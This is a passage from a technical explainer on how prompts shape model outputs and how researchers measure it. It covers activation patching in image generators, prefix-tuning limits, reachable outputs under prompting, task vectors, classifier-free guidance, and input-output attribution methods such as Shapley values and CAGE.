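The colors are determined late partly because the model draws the object in the middle rows. When the object moved down, so did the rows that mattered for color. This doesn't explain how the top few rows, which may contain only background, can determine the number of objects below them. Huang suggests that the early activations hold a layout that all later positions use, while the model looks up the color word again as it draws each part of the object. He did not measure attention, so this remains a hypothesis.

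A less interesting possibility is that patching the top rows is much like giving the model the top of another picture to continue. Huang made these patches in the first layer, where the activations probably still depend heavily on the preceding image token.

Huang compared patching the first 144 tokens with patching the next 144 to check that a patch's location matters, not just its size. Patching the later block instead raised the success rate for color and size from 29% to 58% and lowered it for number and position from 62% to 52%. The two changes differ by 39 percentage points, but with only 10 to 12 pairs per attribute, the 95% confidence interval is 1 to 78 points.

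A repair experiment weakly supports the same conclusion. Huang tried to correct failed pictures by adjusting 16 token positions. The model then satisfied 46.8% of a set of difficult prompts when he chose positions to suit the attribute that had failed, 43.6% when he always used the first positions, and 23.2% when he used late ones, compared with 24.6% without any repair. Adjusting early positions clearly helped more than adjusting late ones, but matching the positions to the attribute added little.

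Diffusion models also tend to settle layout before details, so this order doesn't seem to require denoising. Color was an exception in the prompt-switching experiments of Sammani and colleagues. A diffusion model had to be given the color early, but in Janus-Pro color was among the later properties. The comparison is loose because an early denoising step affects the whole picture, while an early token affects only the top.

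Again, being able to read a property from the activations does not show that the model uses it. A probe could read the object's color from Janus-Pro's image tokens with 67% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. But when Huang added the direction for a different color to the first tokens, it overrode the color in the prompt in only 27% of trials, no more often than a random direction did. Adding it to all the tokens nearly always worked.

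Probes for layout need a further control, because the prompt alone often implies where things go. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) shows this with eight text-only language models that draw mosaics. Probes on the models' activations predicted the average layout better than the words of the prompt did, by 0.164 in R². The study separated the part of each model's layout that the other seven shared from the part specific to that model. The probes could predict only the shared part, so they had detected an interpretation of the prompt common to all the models and found no sign of a model's own plan for the drawing.

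Some image generators that their developers call autoregressive don't work token by token. Like Switti, they work from coarse to fine scales, with all tokens of one scale in parallel. In three such models, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, measured how much each image position takes from the words for a concept through cross-attention. For a position p in a given layer and scale, the score is the length of the vector

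Σⱼ a(p, j) · v(j)

with the results of all heads joined together. The sum runs over the tokens j of the concept, a(p, j) is the attention weight and v(j) is what the head copies from the token. For "The Batman walking in a snowy forest", the tokens would be those of "The Batman". The scores were highest at coarse scales and at a small share of positions.

Jiang and colleagues then gave only the highest-scoring positions the text vectors of a neutral prompt, such as "a person walking in a snowy forest". In the model Infinity-8B, this reduced detections of violent content on a set of test prompts from 1,282 to 251. Image quality on ordinary prompts also fell considerably (FID rose from 29 to 46), so these positions carry more than the unwanted concept.

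## How does a prompt limit what a model can produce?

When Jiang and colleagues gave parts of the image the vectors of a neutral prompt, Infinity-8B produced violent content much less often, but still produced some. Ordinary prompts also make some outputs less likely without ruling them out. In a language model, the softmax gives every token a probability above zero after any prompt, because an exponential is always positive, so a prompt can only move probability from some tokens to others. Some texts still become so improbable that nobody will ever see them. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of one in a thousand, the sequence has a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰.

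The sampling rule, by contrast, can remove options completely. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the shortest list from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales them to sum to one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Temperature, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, sharpens or flattens the distribution without removing anything. For the earlier example with three possible tokens, the rules give:

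| Sampling rule | "sphere" | "cube" | "of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model's own probabilities | 70.5% | 26% | 3.5% |
| temperature 0.7 | 79.8% | 19.1% | 1.1% |
| top-p with p = 0.9 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0 |
| greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Restricting which prompts are allowed can also make some outputs impossible to produce. Under greedy decoding, each prompt has exactly one completion, so a set of prompts can't produce more different completions than it has prompts. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) prompted the open model LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn and got 24,426 different completions. When they replaced the single token with arbitrary vectors, which no written prompt could supply, they found at least 46,812 different ten-token completions.

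### One attention head with a prefix

A soft prompt replaces the embeddings of the first few tokens with learned vectors, which lets developers adapt a model without changing its weights. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) learns separate vectors for these positions in every layer. Such a prefix can reproduce the effect of any written prompt that comes before the text, so any limit on what prefixes can do also applies to those prompts.

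Petrov and colleagues worked out what a prefix does to one attention head. Let eᵢⱼ be the exponential of the match between the query at position i and the key at position j. Without a prefix, the head gives position j the weight

aᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ / Σᵣ eᵢᵣ

Now put one prefix vector s in front of the text, at position 0. The numerators for the text positions stay the same, and the denominator grows by eᵢ₀. If βᵢ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, the new weights on the text are

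a′ᵢⱼ = (1 − βᵢ) · aᵢⱼ, with βᵢ = eᵢ₀ / (eᵢ₀ + Σᵣ eᵢᵣ)

If the head divided its attention among three tokens as 60%, 30% and 10%, and the prefix takes half, the tokens keep 30%, 15% and 5%. The first still gets twice as much as the second. With tᵢ as the old output and W as the matrix that determines what the head copies, the new output is

t′ᵢ = βᵢ · s · W + (1 − βᵢ) · tᵢ

With a one-position prefix, an attention head's output is a weighted mix of its old output and a vector that is the same for every text. The text affects only how much of that vector the head adds. A longer prefix adds a mix of several such vectors. This mix could vary with the text, but Petrov and colleagues found that the head divided its attention among the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input. According to *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), a prefix that is long relative to the text takes a larger share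 of the attention and so changes the output more.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers that they trained on digit sequences. They froze each model and trained only a prefix for a new task.

| What the model had learned | New task | Accuracy with a prefix |
|---|---|---|
| sorting upward | sorting downward | 0% |
| sorting upward, sorting downward, adding 1, adding 2 | any one of the four | 90% to 98% |
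| the same four, in a 40-layer model | sorting upward and adding 1 | 93% |
| the same four, in a 40-layer model | counting how often each digit occurs | 1% |

The model that had learned only to sort in ascending order had a single head, which attended to the smallest digits first. Sorting in descending order requires the head to attend to the largest digits first, and no prefix can make it do so. Retraining all the weights gave 85% on descending order. On the counting task, a prefix for a four-layer model scored 0%, while a small change to the MLP weights with exactly as many adjustable numbers reached 92%, so the number of values in the prefix doesn't alone explain its failure.

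The model that had learned four tasks shows how a successful prompt narrows the output. Nothing in its training indicated which task to perform, so without a prefix it did each about a quarter of the time. The researchers suggest that its attention layer prepares all four solutions and the MLP selects one. Each prefix shifted the activations at the last input position into a separate cluster, and the model then performed the matching task.

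### What this implies for deep models

The derivation assumes that the vectors for the text are the same with and without the prefix, which is true only in the first layer. After that, every position's vector contains some of what the head copied from the prefix. Petrov and colleagues calculated the effect on a second attention layer directly after the first, with no MLP between them. The match between positions i and j becomes the old match, scaled down, plus a constant, a term that depends only on i and a term that depends only on j. The term for j can change which position receives the most attention. Unlike a change to the weights, the prefix still can't add a term that depends on both i and j. The calculation doesn't cover MLPs, which make the effect more complicated.

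So the theorem doesn't identify any output that a deep language model can never produce. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* called soft prompts and prefixes "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning in its conference abstract, but "potentially less expressive" in its April 2024 revision. Petrov and colleagues also say they mostly studied toy problems and that the consequences for large models remain open.

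Several proofs, however, show that some transformers can approximate a wide range of functions when given the right soft prompt. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs transformers that can approximate any function in a broad class this way, but also describes pretrained transformers for which this fails. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) reports a proof that one attention head with the right weights is enough, but notes that the proof doesn't show that training could find the necessary prefix. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) prove that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate any reasonably smooth function of one input point, given a suitable soft prompt.

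Their construction uses the same mixing formula. Each vector in the soft prompt stores one example point xₖ and the value yₖ of the function there. They choose the vectors so that nearly all the attention goes to the prompt, and the output for a new input x is approximately

Σₖ wₖ · yₖ, with wₖ proportional to exp(−‖x − xₖ‖² / 2h²)

where h sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. The layer looks up the stored points near x and averages their values. This doesn't contradict the limit on prefixes, because the text consists of a single token, so there is no relative attention among text tokens to change. The lookup table also gets very long. By Hsu and Lai's error rate, and ignoring logarithmic factors, a tenfold smaller error for a function with bounded slope takes about 32 times as many prompt vectors if the inputs lie on a curve. If they vary in ten dimensions, it takes a million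 times as many.

How a prompt affects a trained model's predictions depends on the model's training. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) studies a model trained to predict tosses of coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Suppose someone wants to adapt it to only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that does so 80% of the time. An ideal predictor with that training treats a prompt as a record of past tosses. After any such record, its probability distribution over the bias has at most one peak, but the new task requires two. Soft prompts improved the trained network's predictions, but they never made it optimal for a mixture of two coins.

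### A task in one vector

People often set a task by giving examples. After "hot → cold, up → down, big →", a capable language model continues with "small", although the prompt never mentions opposites. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) argues that the model often compresses the examples into a single "task vector" and then applies it to the last word.

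To test this, researchers transfer the vector to a prompt with no examples. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) uses 100 prompts, each with 60 examples of one task, and records the activation at the last equals sign in every layer. It then runs the model on a query without examples and replaces the activation at the equals sign with the recorded vector, one layer at a time. The task vector is the one from the layer with the highest accuracy. The prompt used to record the vector should have a different query from the test prompt, so that the vector can't contain the answer. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a transfer as successful if the model does nearly as well as it does with the examples and better than with neither examples nor vector.

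A function vector is similar, but researchers build it from particular attention heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes the original experiment, by Todd and colleagues, on GPT-J and other large models. They used patching to find the heads that contribute most to following the examples, then summed those heads' outputs. When they added this sum to the residual stream during an unrelated prompt, the model performed the task. This fits the idea that a prefix acts as a vector that selects a task, though the function vector comes from several layers and the theorem covers only one head.

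Later tests found limits to this idea. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), effective function vectors mostly came from the colon just before the answer and seldom from other tokens in the examples. In the same study, all attempts at the transfer failed on Gemma3 models. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector acts like a single representative example. If so, it should fail when one example leaves the task ambiguous, as with "3 → 6", which could mean doubling or adding three.

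Researchers also have not settled which heads to use for a function vector. The study of attention mean fields selects the heads whose output during the task differs most from their average output on ordinary text. On one task, only two of its ten heads were among the ten that patching selected, yet the best vector from each set scored 0.40. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) finds another group of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that also represents the task and is largely separate from the function-vector heads. A successful transfer shows that one vector can be enough to set the task, but the model may also represent the task elsewhere when it reads the examples normally.

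### Guidance in image models

Image models can strengthen a prompt with classifier-free guidance. During training, the program leaves out the prompt for some of the images, so the network learns to predict the noise both with a prompt (ε_c) and without one (ε_u). During generation, the sampler runs the network both ways at each step and combines the predictions:

ε = ε_u + w · (ε_c − ε_u)

With w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and with w = 1 the sampler uses the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Larger values exaggerate the difference that the prompt makes. Take a pixel with a noisy value of 0.9 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, and suppose the network predicts noise of 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. The clean value is the noisy value minus 0.5 times the noise, ignoring the scaling of the image:

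| w | Combined noise prediction | Estimated clean value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.35 |

At w = 3, the estimate is well outside the range between the network's own two estimates.

Guidance reduces variety because it favors the images that fit the prompt most clearly. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the scores with and without the prompt is the gradient of log p(c | x), the log probability of the prompt c given the image x. Multiplying this gradient by w corresponds to raising the probability to the power w, so guidance steers toward the sharpened distribution

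p(x) · p(c | x)ʷ

Suppose close-ups and distant shots are equally common, and the prompt "a dog" has a probability of 90% given any close-up and 60% given any distant shot. With w = 1, the ratio of close-ups to distant shots is 1.5 to 1, so 60% of the pictures are close-ups. With w = 5, the ratio becomes 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1. The sharpened distribution then contains 88% close-ups, and the share of distant shots falls from 40% to 12%.

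Even if the network makes no errors, the sampler doesn't draw exactly from this distribution. Exact sampling would need the scores of the sharpened distribution after noise is added, but guidance sharpens distributions that are already noisy. Suppose a noisy picture could equally well have come from the close-up or the distant shot. The prompt's probability given the noisy picture is then the average of 90% and 60%, which is 75%. Guidance raises this average to the fifth power and gets 0.24. The correct calculation raises 90% and 60% to the fifth power before averaging them, which gives 0.33. The size of this error varies from one noisy picture to another, so the gradients are wrong too. At low noise the two calculations agree, but by then the early steps have already decided much of the picture. This error is one reason guidance at high noise can almost eliminate a whole group of valid images,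 as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw in their one-dimensional example.

### Outputs that some prompt can reach

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) used control theory, the study of how to steer systems, to examine which outputs a prompt can make a model produce. They put a prompt of at most k tokens in front of a fixed piece of text. The reachable set contains every output that at least one such prompt produces under greedy decoding. They exclude the trivial solution in which the prompter writes the desired output into the text.

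For a single attention layer, they prove that some outputs are unreachable. As in the prefix formula, the output at a position is a mix of a part from the fixed text and a part from the prompt. Suppose the part from the fixed text points partly away from the target. Then the prompt has to cancel that component, and k tokens can cancel only so much. The target is unreachable if, at any position i,

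length of the component at right angles to the target > k · γᵢ

with

γᵢ = (e^α / gᵢ) · σ_v · M

M is the length of the longest prompt vector, and σ_v is the most that the layer's value matrix can stretch a vector, so σ_v · M limits how much one prompt token can contribute. The term α is the largest possible match between the fixed text and a prompt token, and gᵢ is the sum of the exponentials of the matches within the fixed text. If γᵢ were 0.3, six prompt tokens could cancel at most 1.8 of an unwanted component of length 2, so they would fail. With seven, the theorem no longer rules the target out, but it doesn't guarantee that a prompt can produce it. The bound may be very loose in practice because it depends on e^α, which is already about 22,000 when α is 10. It also doesn't cover the rest of the network.

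Bhargava and colleagues tested whole models by using optimization programs to search for prompts. They took texts of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and tried to make Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b produce a chosen next token with a prompt of at most ten tokens.

| Target token | Share for which the search found a prompt |
|---|---|
| the actual next word in the article | over 97%, all three models |
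| one of the 75 tokens the model considered most likely | over 85%, all three models |
| a token from anywhere in the ranking | 46%, Falcon-7b |

In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely tokens into the most likely. When the search succeeded on targets from the whole ranking, unlikely tokens didn't need noticeably longer prompts than likely ones. An output's low probability under one prompt is therefore poor evidence that no other prompt can produce it. The percentages are lower bounds because the search can miss a prompt that works. The experiments covered only the first token of the output.

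### Estimating the range from random prompts

Searching for a prompt one output at a time is impractical for long texts or pictures. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) considers a measured property of the output, such as how formal a text is or how many objects a picture shows. A value of that property is reachable from a starting context if some allowed prompt produces it, and controllable if it is reachable from every starting context. *GenCtrl* relaxes the second requirement to a large share of contexts, 90% in its experiments.

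To estimate the reachable set, the researchers divide the possible values into N bins, draw m prompts at random from a chosen distribution, run the model on each and record which bins the outputs fall into. For a continuous property, they also count as reached any value within a small tolerance of an observed one.

The number of samples follows from a short argument. Suppose that a random prompt leads to a certain bin with probability at least p. All m samples miss that bin with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The probability of missing at least one of up to N such bins is therefore at most N · (1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, it is enough that

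m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

and m must also be at least N. For 10 bins with p = δ = 0.05, this is ln(0.005) / ln(0.95) = 103.3, so 104 samples are enough. With 95% confidence, they find every bin that at least 5% of the random prompts lead to. The argument needs no information about the model's internals. Cheng and colleagues checked it by running the procedure 200 times on Gemma3-4B, where about 40 samples would have been enough.

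Adding bins only slightly increases the number of samples needed (100 bins need 149), but detecting rarer outputs increases it a lot. One of the paper's examples tests whether prompts can keep a model's toxicity within a certain range, with 8 bins and p = 0.001. The paper says this takes 2,204 samples, but its formula gives 5,073. The lower number appears to come from mixing base-10 and natural logarithms.

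To estimate the controllable set, the algorithm finds a reachable set for each of many random starting contexts and keeps the values reached from every context. With the settings in *GenCtrl*, it needs at least 57 contexts. Each reachable-set estimate then needs much more than 95% confidence, because 57 estimates that are each right 95% of the time are all right only about 5% of the time.

### Covering the range and following the request

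In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for a story with a given level of formality from 0% to 100%. After each answer, the model received a classifier's score and a request to try again, for up to five answers in all. Without examples, none of the models covered the whole range. With five examples in the first prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered all of it, but SmolLM3-3B still didn't. For Qwen3-4B, the median error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

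Full coverage is less impressive than it sounds because the five examples already had formality levels of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and a value counted as reached if an output came within 10 percentage points of it. If the classifier agreed with those labels, a model could cover 80% of the range just by copying the examples. Qwen3-4B came close to copying in the three conversations printed in the paper, where it took the example nearest to the requested level and changed a few words. This worked well for a request of 25.65%, where the second answer scored 25.24%. For a request of 96.31%, the first four answers all scored above 99.6%, and the fifth was identical to the second. These answers still count as reaching 96.31% because they are within the tolerance.

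Success on one property didn't predict success on another. When asked for sentences with a given average word length, Qwen3-4B covered 7% of the range and Gemma3-4B covered 61%. But Qwen3-4B had full control on the apparently trivial task of naming an odd or an even number, and Gemma3-4B did not. Larger Qwen models covered more of the formality range, but without examples even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 if requests and scores were matched at random.

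To test image models, the researchers requested 0 to 20 objects of 80 kinds on a white background and counted the results with an object detector. The best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects, although its counts rose reliably with the number requested (median correlation above 0.9). Some of the error may come from the detector.

The models were worse at placing one object in a corner or the center than at counting, which is consistent with PixArt-Sigma's trouble with spatial relations. They tended to put the object in the center whatever the prompt requested. The paper's main text says that even FLUX-s failed to control location, but a figure caption calls it controllable in theory because it reached all five positions. Similarly, FLUX-s and SDXL covered the full range of color saturation, although the correlation between requested and produced saturation was below 0.1.

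A value counts as reachable if any prompt leads to it, even one that requested a different value. A model whose outputs varied at random regardless of the request could therefore have full coverage. For practical control, the error and the correlation are more informative than coverage.

### Unreachable by which prompts?

When *GenCtrl* classifies a value as unreachable, the result applies only to the prompts that the researchers sampled. In the formality experiment, these all came from one template filled in with different percentages. Other wordings might reach the value, and so might the optimized strings that Bhargava and colleagues searched for, which a template would never generate. The algorithm also isn't guaranteed to find values that fewer than 5% of the sampled prompts produce. Cheng and colleagues say that the guarantees don't transfer to other prompts, starting contexts or ways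 of measuring the output.

Testing a model on a random sample of ordinary requests could support a claim about what it produces for ordinary users. It would not show that the model can't produce harmful text, because an attacker looks for the rare prompt that works. Petrov and colleagues argue that if prompts mostly bring out skills the model already has, then successful prompt attacks show that safety training hid those skills rather than removing them.

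The method also doesn't examine the model's internals, so it can't explain why a value is out of reach. If an image model never puts the dog in the top left corner, the text encoder may have lost the position, the image model may have no attention head that uses it, or other features may outweigh it. In FLUX, for example, prompts for a room without a cat usually failed, even though the model could draw such a room when researchers suppressed the cat features.

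## What do input-output attribution methods measure?

Cheng and colleagues treated each prompt as a whole and estimated the range of outputs that such prompts produce. Input-output attribution starts from one output and divides the responsibility for it among the parts of the prompt. Different methods divide it differently, and a word that matters according to one method may not matter at all according to another.

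### Three methods on a model with two inputs

Suppose a model computes the logical OR of two inputs, each of which is on (1) or off (0), so it outputs 1 if at least one input is on. If both are on, how much does each contribute to the output?

Leave-one-out removes one input at a time and records the change in the output:

αᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

This calculation gave "cube" 30 points in the earlier example. For OR, both scores are 0 because either input alone keeps the output at 1.

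The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, starts with no inputs and adds them one at a time:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [f(S and i) − f(S)]

Here S is the set of inputs added before i. In the OR model, the first input added raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second leaves it unchanged. Each input comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets a score of 1/2.

Integrated gradients move gradually from a baseline b, which stands for the absence of any input, to the real input x, and average the gradient along the way:

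IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t · (x − b)) dt

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from off to on, so the model must also be defined between those values. The function u + v − uv agrees with OR on all four combinations of on and off. Its gradient for u is 1 − v, which falls steadily from 1 to 0 along the path, so u scores 1/2, and so does v. The function u + (1 − u) · v² also agrees with OR on all four combinations, but u scores 2/3 and v scores 1/3. The scores therefore depend on inputs the model is never given. The same is true of text, because the points between two token embeddings don't correspond to words.

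Comparing OR with AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are on, brings out what each method leaves out:

| Model, with both inputs on | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| AND | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Leave-one-out distinguishes the two models, but its scores add up to 0 or 2 when the output is 1. Shapley values add up to 1 but don't show whether the model needed both inputs or just one.

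Researchers often justify a method by the axioms it satisfies. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines two that Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. Linearity requires that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score the method would give it for its own function alone.

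All three methods also satisfy some weaker axioms. Inputs with interchangeable roles get equal scores, and an input that never affects the output gets zero. Implementation invariance requires two models that compute the same function to get the same scores, even if they work differently inside, so we can't tell from the scores which of two equivalent mechanisms a model uses.

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. For a prompt of 20 sentences, leave-one-out takes 21 runs of the model, while exact Shapley values take about a million, one for each subset of the sentences. In practice, programs estimate them from a sample of subsets.

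### Scoring a whole answer

These formulas assume that the output is a single number, so anyone applying them to generated text has to choose one, such as the logit of one token or the log probability of a whole sentence (the sum of its tokens' log probabilities). If a word is removed from the prompt, the model might write a different answer, so *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) feeds the original answer back to the model and reads off the probability of each token.

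For an image, the score could be an object detector's confidence that a certain region shows a cat. The two runs being compared would need the same starting noise.

Many applications need scores for passages rather than words, for example to find out which retrieved document an answer came from. ContextCite, a method from 2024, removes random sets of passages, records how probable the original answer remains, and fits a linear model to the results:

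g(m) = c + Σ wᵢ · mᵢ

Here mᵢ is 1 if passage i is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight wᵢ is the passage's score. The fit is sparse, meaning most weights are zero. If two passages contain the same fact and either is enough, the model is again an OR. An ordinary least-squares fit then gives c = 1/4 and weights of 1/2, so it predicts 1.25 when both passages are present, although the true value is 1. No linear model can represent this redundancy. Other methods estimate leave-one-out scores, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are needed to approximate all of these scores at once.

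The duplicate can also be in the model's weights. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage that correctly states that a command works in version 1 of a programming library. If the model learned this in training, removing the passage changes little, so the passage gets a low score even though it supports the answer. To test this, the researchers compared how four methods, including ContextCite, ranked passages before and after the model was fine-tuned on some of the same information. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

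Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. But the fine-tuned model may depend less on the passage, in which case the lower score correctly measures the text's effect. In practice, a reader can't tell from a low score whether the passage is irrelevant or merely redundant.

### Influence that passes through earlier sentences

An answer also depends on what the model wrote before it. If a model writes an intermediate result and then uses it, the part of the prompt that led to that result may have little direct effect on the final sentence. Most methods for scoring passages ignore this indirect influence.

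Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, include it with a method called CAGE. Despite the title, the graph connects pieces of text and not features inside the model, so it is a token influence graph. For each generated sentence, a method such as leave-one-out scores every earlier sentence in the prompt and the answer. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to one. In an invented example with two prompt sentences, the result might be:

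| Generated sentence | Prompt sentence 1 | Prompt sentence 2 | Reasoning sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Prompt sentence 2 has three times as much direct influence on the answer as sentence 1. CAGE also counts influence that passes through the reasoning, which gives sentence 1 a score of 0.1 + 0.6 · 0.8 = 0.58 and sentence 2 a score of 0.3 + 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.42, so sentence 1 now ranks higher. If A is the matrix of all the direct shares, the sum over paths of every length is (I − A)⁻¹ − I, the same formula that Ameisen and colleagues use to prune attribution graphs.

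Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five scoring methods on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into school math problems and measured coverage, the share of relevant sentences whose score is within 50% of the score each would get if all relevant sentences counted equally.

| Model | Leave-one-out, direct | Leave-one-out, CAGE | Integrated gradients, direct | Integrated gradients, CAGE |
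|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.237 | 0.420 | 0.551 | 0.635 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.437 | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.191 | 0.442 | 0.382 | 0.414 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.230 | 0.425 | 0.582 | 0.580 |

CAGE clearly helped leave-one-out but made little difference to integrated gradients on some models. Coverage also measures agreement with what a person would expect, but a model might not use every relevant sentence, or might use them unequally.

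The other tests deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original output became less probable. CAGE did better than direct scores in all 80 of these comparisons in the main text, by an average of 16% on the math problems and 11% on two other datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185. Walker and Ewetz did not compare CAGE with linear fits such as ContextCite, so it isn't clear which is better.

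CAGE drops negative scores, so it leaves out any sentence that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz defend this because negative values can cancel or make the sums unstable, and allowing them made the explanations considerably less faithful in their tests. They also present the graph as an abstraction, not a description of the model's internal computation. That caution matters in one example, where a model listed facts from its prompt and CAGE gave some credit for the later facts to one the model had already listed. Walker and Ewetz interpret this as the model keeping track of which facts it has used. But the sum over paths would give the same credit if the later sentences depended on the earlier one for any other reason, such as its style.

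### Heat maps from attention

In many image models, cross-attention already links words to places in the picture. A heat map for word j gives image position p the value

Hⱼ(p) = Σ a(p, j)

where a(p, j) is the attention weight from the position to the word. The sum runs over heads, layers and denoising steps, after the program has enlarged all the maps to the same size. DAAM makes maps of this kind for Stable Diffusion. ConceptAttention, a later method for diffusion transformers, compares the vectors that attention layers produce for a concept and for each image position, and does not use the attention weights themselves.

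Heat maps fall between the two kinds of explanation. Like a process explanation, they use the model's internal activations, but they only score words and leave out the intermediate steps. They also violate implementation invariance, since two networks could produce identical pictures with different attention weights.

An attention weight measures how much a position takes from a word's vector, but that vector may contain information about other words. In the T5 version of Wang and colleagues' shape model, the vector for "circle" also contained the spatial relation. A heat map for "circle" would therefore combine the influence of the shape and the relation, and one for "above" could make that word seem unimportant. On short prompts in Qwen-Image, the template tokens received far more attention than the words did, so heat maps for the words would miss what the image took from the template tokens.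 A heat map can show roughly where an object is, but testing whether the word caused it to appear there requires changing the word or its vector.

### The same score for opposite behavior

An attribution method's scores may not measure what a user wants to know, even when the method satisfies its axioms exactly. Suppose a model f has one input, with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. Completeness then fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), regardless of how f behaves near 1.

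| Model | Score | Output if the input rises slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | rises |
| 3x − 2x² | 1 | falls |
| x² − x | 0 | rises |

A positive score therefore doesn't mean that increasing the input increases the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this for complete and linear methods. If the possible models include neural networks of reasonable size, no way of inferring from these scores how a model responds to changes near a given input is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. As an example of such an inference, they cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival outcome.

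The theorem concerns the worst case, so a particular trained model may behave better. But Bilodeau and colleagues report that the methods can also fail on average, both in a theoretical analysis of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. Shapley values still seem to do what they were designed for, which is to divide up the difference from a baseline, but people often use them for something else.

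Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model on inputs chosen to test it. The ordinary gradient is reliable for very small changes to the input, but larger changes require repeated runs. For example, deleting "cube" from a prompt tests whether the model needed the word, while deleting everything else tests whether the word was enough.

### Three criteria, three winners

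The distinction between inputs that are needed and inputs that are enough also affects how researchers evaluate attribution methods. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, November 2026) compares three measures of faithfulness. Infidelity is the average squared error when the scores are used to predict how the output changes. Sufficiency is the drop in the output when only the highest-scoring inputs remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those inputs are removed, so higher is better.

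They constructed a model with four inputs whose output is 20 when all are on. Switching off one input at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then evaluated three sets of scores, using the top two inputs for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

| Scores for the four inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
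| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation first. The first explanation consists of the exact leave-one-out scores, so its infidelity is zero. But the first two inputs alone produce an output of only 1, because the first input has a large effect only when the others are also on.

The model is artificial, but similar disagreements occur in real ones. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) tested explanations of the language models BERT and BART on two classification tasks. Scores for single tokens did better on comprehensiveness, while scores for pairs of phrases did better on sufficiency. Trinh and colleagues saw a larger gap with TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B. The passage it ranked first, given alone, recovered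 46% of the accuracy gained from the full context, but removing that passage reduced that gain by only 6%. Presumably the other passages contained much of the same information.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, and that the right measure depends on what the explanation claims and how people will use it. For example, US lenders must give the principal reasons for denying credit, and it matters whether a reason was necessary for the denial or sufficient to cause it. This is a convincing explanation of why the measures disagree. It also means that CAGE's 80 wins don't show that the sentences it ranks highest would be sufficient to produce the answer, because deletion tests resemble comprehensiveness.

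### What stands for a missing word?

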